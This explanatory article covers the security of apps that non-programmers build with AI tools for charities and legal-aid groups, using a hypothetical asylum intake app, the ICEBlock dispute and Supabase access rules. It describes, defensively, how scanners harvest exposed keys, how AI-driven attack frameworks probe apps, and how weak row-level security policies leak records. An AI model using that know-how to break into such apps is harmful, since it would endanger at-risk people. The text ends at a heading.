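# Safety of Software Built with AI by Non-Programmers for Civil Society Groups

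## The groups, the tools and the parts of a generated app

Charities, legal-aid groups, activist networks and other civil society organisations can now make their own software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. Some of these apps are harmless, such as a map on a homepage, but others store information about at-risk people, meaning people who could face arrest, deportation, violence, outing or persecution if exposed. The builder, the person who has the app made, may be a staff member, volunteer or organiser who cannot review the code, and often nobody else in the group can either. This field is about whether such an app keeps its contents from the wrong people, and how the group could find out.

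### Who builds, and why

Becky Straw co-founded The Adventure Project, a job-creation nonprofit active in Africa. Fine's *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* reports that Straw once paid a developer $7,000 for a website and then for years could not afford to add a map of the group's projects. In 2026 she got the code from Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and added the map herself, without learning any more about programming.

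Speed matters as much as money. *Built by User* (Vota, 2026) describes the older way for an NGO to get software, which involves a funding proposal, a consultant, a tender and a choice among vendors, and produces a platform after a year and a quarter of a million dollars. Vota, who writes about technology for NGOs and had no engineering background, made a working search tool for some 12,000 grant opportunities in an afternoon. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, introduced activists to building software with AI at its Oslo Freedom Forum in May 2025. According to the foundation's *HRF explains* (2025), its technical lead Justin Moon and the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey made a partner organisation's new website there in eight minutes, by voice.

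These are success stories from enthusiasts. The tools are mostly websites, maps and grant finders, and none of them holds records of asylum cases. The stories show that people without training can get working software, which explains the appeal to a group with no developer on staff.

It is unknown how many groups build software with AI. The available figures on AI in the sector cover other tasks. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) covers a survey with 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities. It reports that 79% of charities routinely use AI and 56% name limited skills as the biggest barrier. *What the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 tells us about the future* (McMinn, 2026) reports that about 60% of charities use AI for everyday tasks such as emails and meeting notes, and 47% for research. It does not list writing software among the uses. *Choosing Your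 AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) describes an international survey of nonprofits in which more than half of respondents use AI to summarise documents, do research and support administration. It also gives no figure for writing software.

The British government's figure is much lower. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which used a representative sample, found that only 25% of charities were using AI, adopting it or considering it. The government conducted its interviews in the second half of 2025, so timing may explain part of the gap. Self-selection probably explains part of it too, since charities that fill in a questionnaire about digital skills are likely to be keener on digital tools than the average charity. The lower figure is the better guide to charities as a whole, though the people building apps with AI are presumably at the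 keener ones.

The government survey is more useful on capacity. Thirty per cent of charities had someone at board level responsible for cyber security, and 17% ran cyber security training or awareness sessions for staff. Outside security or IT consultants were the most common source of advice, but only 13% of charities named them. Among the charities using or considering AI, 27% had at least one practice for managing its security risks. Humanitarian organisations, which often work with displaced people, look similar, at least in their written rules. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* cites a January 2026 survey in which 95% of respondents used AI tools but fewer than a quarter worked somewhere with a formal AI policy.

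Figures for security staff are harder to find. SecureAZ, a cybersecurity nonprofit, wrote in ASU Lodestar Center's *Responsible AI* that many nonprofits lack a dedicated security team, but didn't say how many. The nearest evidence is about technology staff in general. *Contemporary Practices in Nonprofit Technology Use and Management* (Bovee-Gazett and Samuels, 2025) analysed self-assessments by 1,283 nonprofits and found that having dedicated technology staff correlated more strongly with low technology risk than any other trait examined. Smaller and newer organisations reported more risk. The questionnaire's definition of risk covers leadership and planning as well as security, and the organisations rated themselves, so the study cannot show that hiring a technician makes an app safer. It does suggest that the groups with the most reason to build their own tools are also the least able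 to check them.

Some nonprofits have people who can check AI-generated software. HSF, which supports students and parents across the United States on a budget of about $70 million, also has AI agents write its prototypes. Wong and colleagues report that its software engineers then validate each prototype and add the security features. A volunteer-run legal clinic has AI agents to write its software but no engineers to validate or secure it.

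### Vibe coding and the tools for it

Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described talking to a coding tool by voice, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He wrote that you could "forget that the code even exists" and that the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

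The phrase spread quickly, and many people now use it for any programming with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, argues for the narrower meaning: telling an AI what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. The entry proposes the name "agentic programming" for when programmers let an AI write everything but still review the code and care about its structure. The distinction matters for safety because in vibe coding nobody reads the code. Unlike Karpathy, who chose not to read it, a charity volunteer who cannot program would be unable to review it.

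According to the entry, vibe coding suits only disposable software used by its author alone or by a close group who "understand and accept the risks involved". A form for asylum seekers does not meet that condition, because the people a leak would harm had no part in deciding how to build it.

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code on request. Different kinds leave the builder with different amounts of work. *Vibe Coding*, Collins's guide for charities, recommends the general chat assistants (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) for getting started, but not for putting an app on the web. Code-writing agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex go further by reading a whole body of code, editing its files and running tests. Vota notes that they produce standard code that the user owns and can run anywhere. Somebody still has to choose where the app will run and where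 its data will be stored, even if the agent then sets everything up.

An app builder is a hosted service, such as Lovable or Replit, that generates an app from a description and puts it online. On Lovable, a person describes the app, looks at the result and publishes it from the same site. Collins lists a free plan and paid ones from around £19 a month. This is the most natural route for someone who doesn't know what a server is. Because one company writes the code, runs the app and controls publishing, it could also check an app before it goes live. Someone who uses an agent alone may have no company in a position to make that check.

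Vendors of older "low-code" products such as Airtable and Bubble also promised software without programmers, but users of these products assemble apps from blocks the vendor has made. The blocks limit what a group can build, and the vendor remains responsible for much of what happens inside them. With generated code, as Vota points out, maintenance, debugging and security risk pass to the builder.

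### One submission through the intake app

The intake app is an invented example. A legal-aid group keeps its requests for help in a spreadsheet and is losing track of them. A volunteer asks an app builder for a web form where asylum seekers can enter their name, phone number, address, country of origin and the story of why they fled, and attach a photo of an identity document. The volunteer also asks for a private page where caseworkers can read the cases. The app is online by that evening.

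When a woman opens the form on her phone, her browser, the program that displays web pages, first downloads the page, including the code that draws the form and makes the buttons respond. Anyone who visits the address receives the same code and can read it from a menu in any major desktop browser, so nothing in it can stay secret.

When she presses Submit, the browser puts her answers in a request and sends it to the app's API. An API, short for application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The intake app might accept "add a case", "list all cases" and "fetch case 212". The web pages are a convenient way to send these requests, but anybody who learns the API's address can write one by hand and send it without opening the page. The padlock in the browser's address bar means that outsiders cannot read a request in transit, but it doesn't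 limit who can send one.

The request goes to a server, a program on a rented computer that the group never sees. The server checks the submission, for example that the phone number field contains a phone number, and passes it on to be stored. Some generated apps have no server of their own, so the browser sends its requests straight to the database, and rules inside the database must provide all the protection.

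Her answers go into a hosted database, which another company runs on its own machines. The database has a table with one row for each person who has asked for help. The photo of her identity document goes to file storage, and her row keeps only a link to it. The database and the file storage need separate protection, because if the file storage is public, anyone who obtains the link can open the photo, even if her row is well protected.

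The server also sends some of what she wrote to other companies. It uses an email service to alert the caseworker on duty, and perhaps a translation service to put her story into English. If the alert quotes her story, the caseworker's inbox and the email company each hold a copy, and the rules in the group's database don't apply to either copy.

To use these services, the server sends a secret key, a long string of characters that identifies a request as coming from the group's account. Anyone who has the key can use it. Visitors can't see the key if it is kept on the server, but if the coding assistant has written it into the page's code, every visitor downloads it along with the form. A stranger could then use a secret key to the email service to send mail in the group's name, or one that gives full control of the database to read every case.

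When a caseworker wants to read the new submission, the app asks for an email address and a password. This is authentication, which means checking who a user is. The app must then decide what this user may see or change, which is authorization. People easily mistake authentication for authorization because a login page is visible and feels like a lock. For example, an app might also let asylum seekers create accounts to follow their own cases. If the server lets anyone who has logged in list all cases, any of these asylum seekers can read everybody's story, and so can an informer who signs up with a false name. Security specialists call this failure of authorization broken access control.

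It is one kind of vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the app should not allow. The result is exposure, which means that unauthorized people can reach the data, whether or not anyone has taken it.

### Why a working app can be unsafe

That evening the volunteer tests the app by submitting a made-up case through the form, then logs in as a caseworker and sees the case in the list. This method works well for faults that somebody notices. If the Submit button had done nothing, the volunteer would have seen it at once and told the assistant. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Moon and Dorsey worked this way in Oslo. When something failed, they asked the agent to "fix it", and a few minutes later it had done so.

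Suppose instead that the server lacks the line of code that checks whether the sender of "list all cases" is a caseworker. The form still submits, the login page still asks for a password, and the list still appears. Every screen the volunteer visits looks the same as it would with the check in place. Only someone who sends the request from the wrong account, or without logging in, would see the difference, and the volunteer has no reason to try that and may not know it is possible.

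An app is safe if it refuses the requests it should refuse, but ordinary use mostly tests whether it works, meaning that legitimate requests succeed. People therefore notice when an app becomes too strict. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe a system they were building with prompts, in which the AI regenerated one component and changed its authentication method. Other components that depended on it began to fail with authorization errors, so the team knew something was wrong. A fault that makes an app too permissive produces no complaints, because it doesn't block anyone.

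A generated app can look more finished than it is, which makes this worse. Waseem and colleagues found that their early versions looked attractive and almost ready for release, but the requirements the assistant wrote for them often left out qualities such as security and reliability, which do not belong to any single feature. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from prototypes that software professionals built, not from civil society apps. Those professionals could read the code when a problem persisted, and in one case they found the cause only by doing so. The volunteer can judge the app only by what is on the screen and by the original description. If that description did not say that applicants must not see one another's cases, an app that shows every case to every applicant would still match it.

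## Who wants the data and the ways they can get it

The harm from exposed data depends on who finds it. A stranger who comes across the intake app's case list might close the page, sell the identity documents or pass the addresses to a government. The volunteer who made the app in one evening did not write a threat model, which security specialists use to prepare for these possibilities. A threat model states what a group must protect and from whom, what those people can do, and what harm would follow.

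The documented cases mostly involve lawyers, activists and one programmer's app, rather than apps that non-programmers built with AI. They still apply to such apps because most ways of getting the data bypass the code, whatever its quality.

### A threat model for the intake app

Most of what needs protecting is the information people enter on the form. Their stories may also name others who never saw the form, such as a brother still at home or a friend who paid for the journey. The group also needs to protect caseworkers' passwords and the app's secret keys, which give access to everything else, and the fact that someone contacted the group, which suggests that the owner of a phone number is seeking asylum. It also needs to keep the records correct and the form online, or people may miss legal deadlines.

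The table sets out who might threaten the woman who submitted her case through the form.

| Who | What they want | What they can do | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | Anything they can sell or use for blackmail | Scan huge numbers of sites, send phishing emails | Fraud, extortion, identity theft |
| Political opponents and harassers | Names to publish, or an end to the group's work | Sign up or volunteer under false names, flood the form, leak what they find | Outing, threats, closure of the service |
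| An abusive partner or relative | Her whereabouts | Guess her password, use her phone, ring the office and pretend to be family | Violence |
| The state she fled | Her story, contacts and relatives | Send informers, buy spyware | Persecution, reprisals against her family |
| The state she lives in | Addresses, immigration status, networks of helpers | Seize devices, demand records, buy spyware, combine government databases | Arrest, detention, deportation |

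Criminals are the most likely attackers, and because their programs try any internet address they can find, being small and obscure gives a group little protection. An abusive husband is easier to overlook. He needs no technical skill, may know the passcode to his wife's phone, and wants only her record. A group that thinks only about hackers could protect its app well and still have a volunteer give her new address to a caller claiming to be her brother.

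Political hackers have already targeted immigration records. In May 2025, someone claiming a connection to the hacker movement Anonymous gave the news website 404 Media hundreds of flight manifests from GlobalX, an airline that runs deportation flights. The manifests named passengers who had not appeared on any government list. The leak helped people looking for the missing, but it also exposed deportees' names to strangers. Hackers hostile to migrants could steal and leak a legal-aid group's records in the same way.

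Among those who want a person's data, the government of the country where they live usually has the widest reach. 404 Media reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses databases that other agencies built for other purposes. The tax authority agreed to give immigrants' addresses to ICE. A case-management system from the company Palantir lets officers filter people by birthplace, tattoos or place of employment, and ICE's face-recognition app compares a face with 200 million images. This pooling makes small leaks more useful. An agency may be able to look up the name and other details behind a phone number that would be worth little to a thief on its own.

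### Searching for flaws, and what AI changes

People who scan for open databases usually have no particular victim in mind. A program collects website addresses, downloads the code of each page and searches it for a secret key or the address of a database. It then sends the database a request, such as "list all cases", and saves whatever comes back. If the database rejects the request, the program moves on to the next site. Correct code and settings close this route almost completely, so it is the only route that depends mainly on the quality of the app.

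Small groups used to be partly protected because attackers had limited time. Testing an unfamiliar app by hand takes hours, and a legal-aid group with a few hundred cases was rarely worth the effort. AI has reduced that effort. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to probe a system and break in. Security professionals originally designed them for authorised tests.

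*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with access that resellers provide illegally. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts immediately and cost little to run at scale. They exploit old weaknesses, and two of the agency's examples could apply to the intake app. Attackers can now take minutes to find a misplaced key or an unprotected API that might previously have gone unnoticed for years.

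The agency did not give a figure for charities, and it reported incidents across several sectors rather than specifically in small groups. It is also unclear how far the change has gone. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software vendors were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The warning three weeks later suggests that attackers were already exploiting familiar mistakes, even if they were not yet using the newly discovered flaws.

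AI changes what adversaries can do more than who they are. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. AI probably also helps after a theft, since a thief who steals 300 stories in Dari or Tigrinya no longer needs a translator to find the ones they could use for blackmail.

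The frameworks send many suspicious requests that somebody watching the system could notice, although the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier. The agency also found that established security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. These findings help an organisation that has someone to watch the system and apply the practice, but the intake app has only a volunteer who doesn't know that the requests leave a trace.

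### Joining under a false name

Correct authorization stops an informer who signs up as an applicant from reading other people's cases, but it cannot stop an informer whom the group has made a caseworker.

Groups that rely on volunteers let in new people all the time, often quickly and during a crisis. Suppose an opponent offers to translate, and the group gives them a caseworker's login. The app then shows them the case list, as the builder intended, and they can copy a few cases per shift without sending any unusual requests. Letting caseworkers open only the cases assigned to them would reduce the damage, but somebody has to think of that rule and ask the AI assistant for it. The original request was only for a page where caseworkers can read the cases.

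Opponents can also do harm without reading the data. They could submit a few hundred invented cases, which would make the real ones hard to find, and every record would pass the server's checks.

### Attacking staff and their phones

In a phishing attack, a caseworker gets an email that appears to come from the app builder or a colleague, with a link to a copy of the login page. When the caseworker types in a password, the attacker receives it and uses it to log in to the real app. The server accepts the login because the password is correct and belongs to someone entitled to read the cases. Phishing costs little and works against any app that relies on passwords alone, so a small group is more likely to encounter it than spyware.

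Spyware takes over the phone. According to 404 Media, ICE paid $2 million to Paragon, an Israeli company whose tool, Graphite, lets government agencies break into a phone remotely. One method is to send a PDF over WhatsApp, which compromises the phone when it loads the file, without the owner clicking anything. Graphite targets messages in encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it, and spyware on that phone can then read it. The same access would expose the intake app if the caseworker were logged in.

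The purchase alone doesn't show whom ICE has targeted, and 404 Media has sued for the contract records. Governments elsewhere have used Graphite against people who help migrants. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users, including journalists and members of civil society, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found traces of it on the phones of two founders of an Italian organisation that rescues migrants at sea. Ninety is a minimum, because it covers only one company's spyware on one messaging service. Still, such a small number suggests that customers choose their targets individually, so groups whose work makes them obvious targets remain at risk.

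Outside the app itself, keeping a phone updated helps protect against spyware, as does Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that spyware often exploits.

Officials can also take the phone. *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer's Phone* (Rahman, 2026) describes the seizure of a phone belonging to Andrew Lattarulo, who represents immigrants and posts popular videos about their rights. In September 2025, three border agents and an officer from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of ICE, stopped him as he got off a plane in Boston. They seized his phone without a warrant, downloaded a complete copy of its data and returned the phone eight days later.

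The government denied targeting Lattarulo for his speech and linked the seizure to an inquiry into whether his law firm employed people without permission to work. In November 2026 a federal judge found that he was likely to prove retaliation and barred the government from searching the copy of his phone. Officials had said they intended to convert the data into a readable format and search it if the court allowed. The government therefore held any client information on the phone for over a year, and whether that information stayed private depended on a lawsuit.

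A caseworker's phone could hold much of the intake app's data without anyone planning it. Besides the email alerts, it may have a browser still logged in to the app and identity documents in its downloads folder.

### Demanding records from the companies that hold them

The database, email and translation companies each hold part of the intake app's data. The host, which runs the server, may also keep logs of visitors. If the caseworkers' page shows clients on a map, the map service may receive each client's address. A government that wants the data can go to any of these companies instead of to the group.

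In the United States, agencies can issue some kinds of subpoena, a formal demand for records, without a judge's approval, but a search warrant requires it. The app's authorization rules don't protect the data from either, because the company hosting the database can get the records without going through the app. Hosted databases usually encrypt what they store, which protects the data if someone steals a disk but often not from a legal demand, because the company normally holds the key and can read the records.

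Such demands have reached activist groups. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which ICE is part, subpoenaed Meta about the social media accounts of two groups, one in California and one in Pennsylvania, that share information on immigration enforcement. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing from a related dispute, records that DHS withdrew both subpoenas when people challenged them in court. *ICEBlock creator devastated by Google, Apple decision to remove app* (Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan, 2025) reports that the alert network StopICE.Net also challenged a subpoena for its Instagram data and won a temporary block.

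These cases show that a challenge can work, but in each one the group found out in time and had a lawyer. A gag order may forbid the company to tell anyone about a demand, and a company with no stake in the group's work may prefer to comply.

The AI provider also receives data, which is easy to forget because the volunteer thinks of it as a tool for making the app. Its chat history contains a description of how the app works, perhaps with passwords and keys. It may also contain case records. If the case list displays badly and the volunteer pastes in a screenful of real records so that the assistant can fix it, those records become part of the conversation and may stay there long after the group has deleted them from its database.

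Courts and investigators have already sought AI chat records. In 2025 HSI obtained a warrant for OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from two prompts the user had described to an undercover agent. The warrant also covered the user's other conversations and payment data. The investigation concerned child sexual abuse, not immigration or a civil society group, but HSI also took Lattarulo's phone. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The obligation lasted until late September. If a volunteer deleted a chat history that June, OpenAI may still have had the records.

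### What metadata reveals

A company or agency can learn a lot from metadata without reading a single case. Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who sent it, when and from where. It builds up through ordinary use, and the person who built the app may not know it exists.

When someone opens the intake form, the server receives the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, so that it can send the page back. An internet provider can often identify which customer was using that address at a given time. A log entry showing that a form was submitted from that address at 9.14 p.m. could therefore lead to a household, even if the form asked for no name. The match may be less precise on shared wifi or a mobile network. The photo of the identity document can also reveal when and where it was taken, because phones often store the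 time and coordinates in the image file.

If the group later replaces the web form with a phone app, Apple and Google will link each download to an account, which usually has a name, phone number or payment card. If only asylum seekers have reason to install the app, the list of downloads is close to a list of asylum seekers.

Phone notifications also leave records with Apple or Google. To send one, an app's server gives the company the message and a push token, a long identifier for the device that should receive it. The company then delivers the alert. Even if the message reads only "You have an update", the company knows which app sent it, when, and to which device, and may be able to connect the device to an account. US senator Ron Wyden disclosed in December 2023 that governments had been demanding such records from both companies.

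Location is the most revealing of these records because repeated readings show a person's routine. If a phone is at one address every night and at a legal-aid office on two mornings, the records suggest where its owner lives and that they may be seeking legal help. An app that asks for location only to show the nearest office may still send it to a map service, which can link it to the phone's IP address.

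A builder can reduce some of this by asking the assistant to strip coordinates from photos and to keep logs for only a few days. But no code in the intake app can delete the records that Apple, Google or an internet provider keeps.

### ICEBlock's promise of anonymity

The iPhone app ICEBlock is an example of how far an experienced developer can get with these problems. Joshua Aaron, a self-taught programmer who has written code since the fourth grade, started building it in January 2025. A user taps a map to report ICE agents nearby, and other users within five miles get an alert. Reports disappear after a few hours. By October 2025 the app had more than a million users.

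Aaron tried to protect ICEBlock's users by holding no data about them. The complaint filed for him by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and a law firm describes an app with no accounts, names, phone numbers or email addresses. According to EFF, Aaron designed it not to collect or keep device identifiers, IP addresses or activity logs. This design is much stronger than the intake app's, but it was possible only because ICEBlock can work without identifying its users. A legal-aid group needs contact details so that it can call people back.

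Aaron went further and promised that reports were "completely anonymous" and impossible to trace to individual users. The security researcher Micah Lee objected in *Unfortunately, the ICEBlock app is activism theater* that Aaron had published no code, threat model or technical documents to support this. Lee volunteers with NorCal Resist, a group that defends immigrants in northern California, and had questioned Aaron at a hackers' conference in August 2025.

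The best available test largely supported Aaron. Cooper Quintin, a security researcher at EFF, took the app apart in July 2025, before EFF represented Aaron in court. He found that it did not contact third parties or send the user's location to the developer, and that its requests to Apple's cloud servers were not tied to the phone's ID or the user's iCloud account. Lee accepts these findings, but he could not establish what Apple would be able to hand over in response to a subpoena. *Security Vulnerabilities in ICEBlock* (Schneier, 2025) had raised the same problem, arguing that what the app stores matters less than what it might reveal through its close ties to the iPhone's operating system.

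The dispute is therefore mostly about the promise of complete anonymity. Aaron could truthfully promise that he held no data about his users, but he could not promise complete anonymity because Apple owned part of the system. The wording EFF quotes from ICEBlock's website in 2026, "as much anonymity as possible", is easier to defend.

Lee also criticized ICEBlock over false reports. In his experience, most reported ICE sightings are honest mistakes. Of the 10 to 15 he checked in person, one was real, and he guesses that about 98% of reports are false. His estimate comes from volunteering with one local group and doesn't measure ICEBlock's accuracy. An App Store review complained that political opponents were deliberately posting false information. Aaron replied that the app made mass fake reports impossible, partly because users could report only within five miles of their own location. Lee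 then faked his phone's location so that the app placed him at the Eiffel Tower while he was at home in California.

When people at the conference asked Aaron to publish the code so that others could check it, he said "Absolutely not," saying he didn't want the government to know how the app worked. Lee pointed out that widely trusted privacy tools such as Signal publish their code, and that a determined agency can work out how an app works without it, as Quintin had. When asked what he would do if the government tried to make him spy on users, Aaron said he would refuse in blunt terms. He didn't describe a plan, though officials could back such a demand with a gag order and the threat of jail.

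Aaron had called the app's server highly secure. In *ICEBlock handled my vulnerability report in the worst possible way*, Lee found that it reported an old version of Apache (the program that delivers its web pages) with known critical vulnerabilities. Lee told Aaron privately on 1 September 2025 and published his general criticism of the app an hour and a half later, mentioning outdated software without details. Aaron accused him of lying and blocked him. Lee warned him again two days later and set a deadline of 8 September. When it passed, Lee published the details, and Aaron updated the software within hours.

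Lee inferred the flaw from the version number and did not break in, and he doesn't know whether the server held any data about ICEBlock users, so the episode doesn't show that anyone was exposed. But a skilled developer, working alone and under threat, took a week to install a routine update after a specific warning. The volunteer who built the intake app might not understand such a warning, or might not have a contact address where anyone could send one.

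### Getting the app taken down

An adversary who can't get the data may try to get the app removed instead. On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock from its App Store. US Attorney General Pam Bondi said her office had contacted Apple that day, "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store". Apple also removed similar apps, as did Google.

Bondi's stated reason was that the app was "designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs". Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that officials had stepped up their warnings the month before, after a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas. Officials said he had searched for apps that tracked ICE agents, but did not say whether he had used one. Bondi later told a Senate committee that people had been posting where officers lived, a claim Aaron's lawyers call false. Apple wrote to Aaron that information from law enforcement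 showed the app's purpose was to provide officers' locations, which "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group".

Aaron answered that nobody needs an app to know that ICE agents are at an ICE facility. In a statement to 404 Media, quoted in *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*, he also compared ICEBlock to the speed trap reports in Apple's own Maps. Apple's staff and lawyers had reviewed the app for about five weeks before approving it in April, and Aaron told the company that the app's features had not changed since. Sherman Austin, who founded StopICE.Net, saw the removals as an attempt to control information. Other critics worried about the precedent. The civil rights lawyer Alejandra Caraballo recalled that in 2019, under Chinese pressure, Apple had removed an app for tracking police in Hong Kong.

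Removing an app from an app store can weaken its users' security. People who already had ICEBlock could keep it, but Aaron could no longer send them updates, including security fixes. Anyone who deleted the app or changed phones could not download it again. If a researcher had found a serious flaw the day after the removal, hundreds of thousands of phones might have been left with it. A web app like the intake form avoids the app stores, and its builder can fix it for everyone at once, but the host can still shut it down.

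Aaron sued, arguing that officials had coerced Apple and threatened him with prosecution for protected speech. By then he had hired a criminal lawyer and stopped carrying his main phone abroad because he feared border officers would search it. On 30 March, the government filed *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) to ask the court to dismiss the case. The suit was still going on in July, according to *Aaron v. Bondi* (Vamshidhar and Martire, 2026).

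The creator of Eyes Up, a different app for tracking ICE, also sued after the government pressed Apple to remove it, and has had more success. MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge* (2026) reports that in June the administration urged a judge to throw out claims that officials had censored tools for reporting ICE activity. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reported in November, more than a year after Apple pulled ICEBlock, that the government had settled the Eyes Up suit after a judge found that its demands had probably violated the creator's right to free speech.

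## How a generated app leaves its database open

In many generated apps, the browser connects directly to a hosted database, and nobody has set rules for which requests the database should refuse. This is a form of broken access control, which Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found among the main flaws in the AI-built apps they audited. The group can fix an open database because the mistake is in the app itself, whereas phishing, subpoenas and seized phones would threaten the intake app however well the coding assistant had written it.

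### The key that every visitor receives

*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, by Semafor technology editor Reed Albergotti, reported that Lovable offered its customers an easy connection to Supabase, a company that hosts databases, rather than building their databases itself (Albergotti, 2025). The intake app could easily have the same arrangement. Supabase runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and adds an API that lets a web page read and write records without a server in between.

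Every request to this API carries a key. Supabase's *API keys* describes two main kinds. A publishable key identifies the app rather than the person using it, and is meant to give only limited access. It sits in the web page's code, where any visitor can read it. A secret key gives full access to the project's data.

A visible publishable key is therefore normal. Safety depends on what the database allows the key's holder to do, and PostgreSQL makes two checks before answering a request. It first checks grants, which determine whether a category of user may perform an operation, such as reading or deleting, on a table at all. It then applies row-level security, whose rules, called policies, determine which records each user may read or change. Supabase puts people who have not signed in into a category named `anon` and those who have signed in into `authenticated`.

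Supabase projects traditionally granted both categories every privilege on every new table. Where those grants remain, only the policies stop someone with the publishable key from reading or changing the data.

### Four sets of rules for the intake app

The intake app keeps its requests for help in a table named `cases`. The assistant might create it like this and stop:

```sql
create table cases (
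  id uuid primary key default gen_random_uuid(),
  name text,
  phone text,
  story text,
  caseworker_id uuid
);
```

These lines create the columns, including one for the account of the caseworker who handles each case, but they don't turn on row-level security. As Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains, any category of user with a grant can read and write a table without it. With the traditional grants in place, a stranger who has the publishable key can read every story, change a phone number or delete every record. The login page doesn't prevent this, because the stranger's request doesn't pass through it.

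A more careful assistant turns on row-level security and adds a policy:

```sql
alter table cases enable row level security;

create policy "Signed-in users read cases"
on cases for select
to authenticated
using ( true );
```

Once the first line has run, PostgreSQL hides every row from ordinary users until a policy allows access. The policy here lets signed-in users read (`select`) any row that meets the condition in brackets. Since that condition is "true", they can read every row.

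This keeps strangers out only until they sign up. Supabase's *General configuration* describes a setting named "Allow new users to sign up". If it is on, anyone can become a signed-in user in a minute or so. Asking newcomers to confirm their email address proves only that they can read that inbox. Supabase also offers anonymous accounts, which count as `authenticated` too. Removing the sign-up button from the page wouldn't help, because people can send the sign-up request without it.

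If the group turns sign-up off and creates its caseworkers' accounts itself, the policy does what the volunteer originally asked for. Every caseworker, including an opponent who joined as a translator, can still copy the whole list.

The group can narrow access by matching each case to its caseworker:

```sql
drop policy "Signed-in users read cases" on cases;

create policy "Caseworkers read own cases"
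on cases for select
to authenticated
using ( caseworker_id = (select auth.uid()) );
```

`auth.uid()` is the ID of the account that sent the request. The database compares it with the caseworker recorded in each row and returns only the rows that match. This filter applies to every request, so even a handwritten request for all cases returns only the sender's own. A new account matches no rows and gets an empty list. A case with no caseworker yet doesn't match any account, so the group would need a separate rule that lets a coordinator assign new cases.

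The line that drops the old policy is essential but easy to forget. Policies are permissive by default, and according to Postgres Pro's *CREATE POLICY*, a row needs to pass only one permissive policy, along with any restrictive ones. If the assistant adds the strict policy and leaves the loose one in place, every account can still read every case. The volunteer may not notice, because the web page's code might filter the list to show each caseworker only their own cases. Signing in with a second account might not reveal the problem either, unless the tester checks what the database returns.

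Some assistants may instead label certain accounts as caseworkers and write a policy that checks the label. Supabase can store an account's label in either of two places, one of which users can edit. If the policy relies on the editable one, an informer can become a caseworker by changing their own label. Users can't edit the other, but a policy may read it from an outdated login token, so a volunteer whom the group has just expelled could keep access until the token renews. Views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, can also expose records. By default, a view ignores the policies on the tables it draws from, so a "case summary" view could show data that the policies were meant to hide.

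The public form still needs a rule of its own. With row-level security on and only reading allowed, the database refuses new submissions. The following lines let anyone add a case, and they leave reading to the caseworker policy above:

```sql
revoke all on cases from anon, authenticated;
grant insert on cases to anon, authenticated;
grant select on cases to authenticated;

create policy "Anyone can submit a case"
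on cases for insert
to anon, authenticated
with check ( caseworker_id is null );
```

The first line takes back the old grants, which policies do not remove. The next two lines let everyone add rows (`insert`) but let only signed-in users read them. The condition after `with check` requires a new row to have no caseworker assigned, so that nobody can place an invented case directly in a particular caseworker's list. The woman who submits the form can't read any case afterwards, including her own. To edit cases, caseworkers would need another grant and another policy.

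This table shows who can read what under each set of rules, assuming that anyone can sign up and that the traditional grants stay in place until the last set removes them.

| Rules on the `cases` table | Stranger | New account | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row-level security | Every case, and can change or delete them | Every case, and can change or delete them | Every case, and can change or delete them |
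| Signed-in users can read everything | Nothing | Every case | Every case |
| Each case matched to its caseworker | Nothing | Nothing | Only their own cases |
| Add-only form, with cases matched to caseworkers | Nothing, but can add a case | Nothing, but can add a case | Only their own cases, and can add one |

An add-only form can fail with a confusing error. Programs often add a record and request a copy of it in one step, and the database rejects the whole step if the sender isn't allowed to read that record. Supabase's *Storage error* documents this for file uploads, which can fail with a message that the new row "violates row-level security policy" even if the rule for adding is correct. The intake form also uploads a photo, so the volunteer may well see this error. A policy that lets everyone read would remove the error but expose the records. For the form itself, it is safer to stop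 requesting the copy.

### The flaw recorded against Lovable

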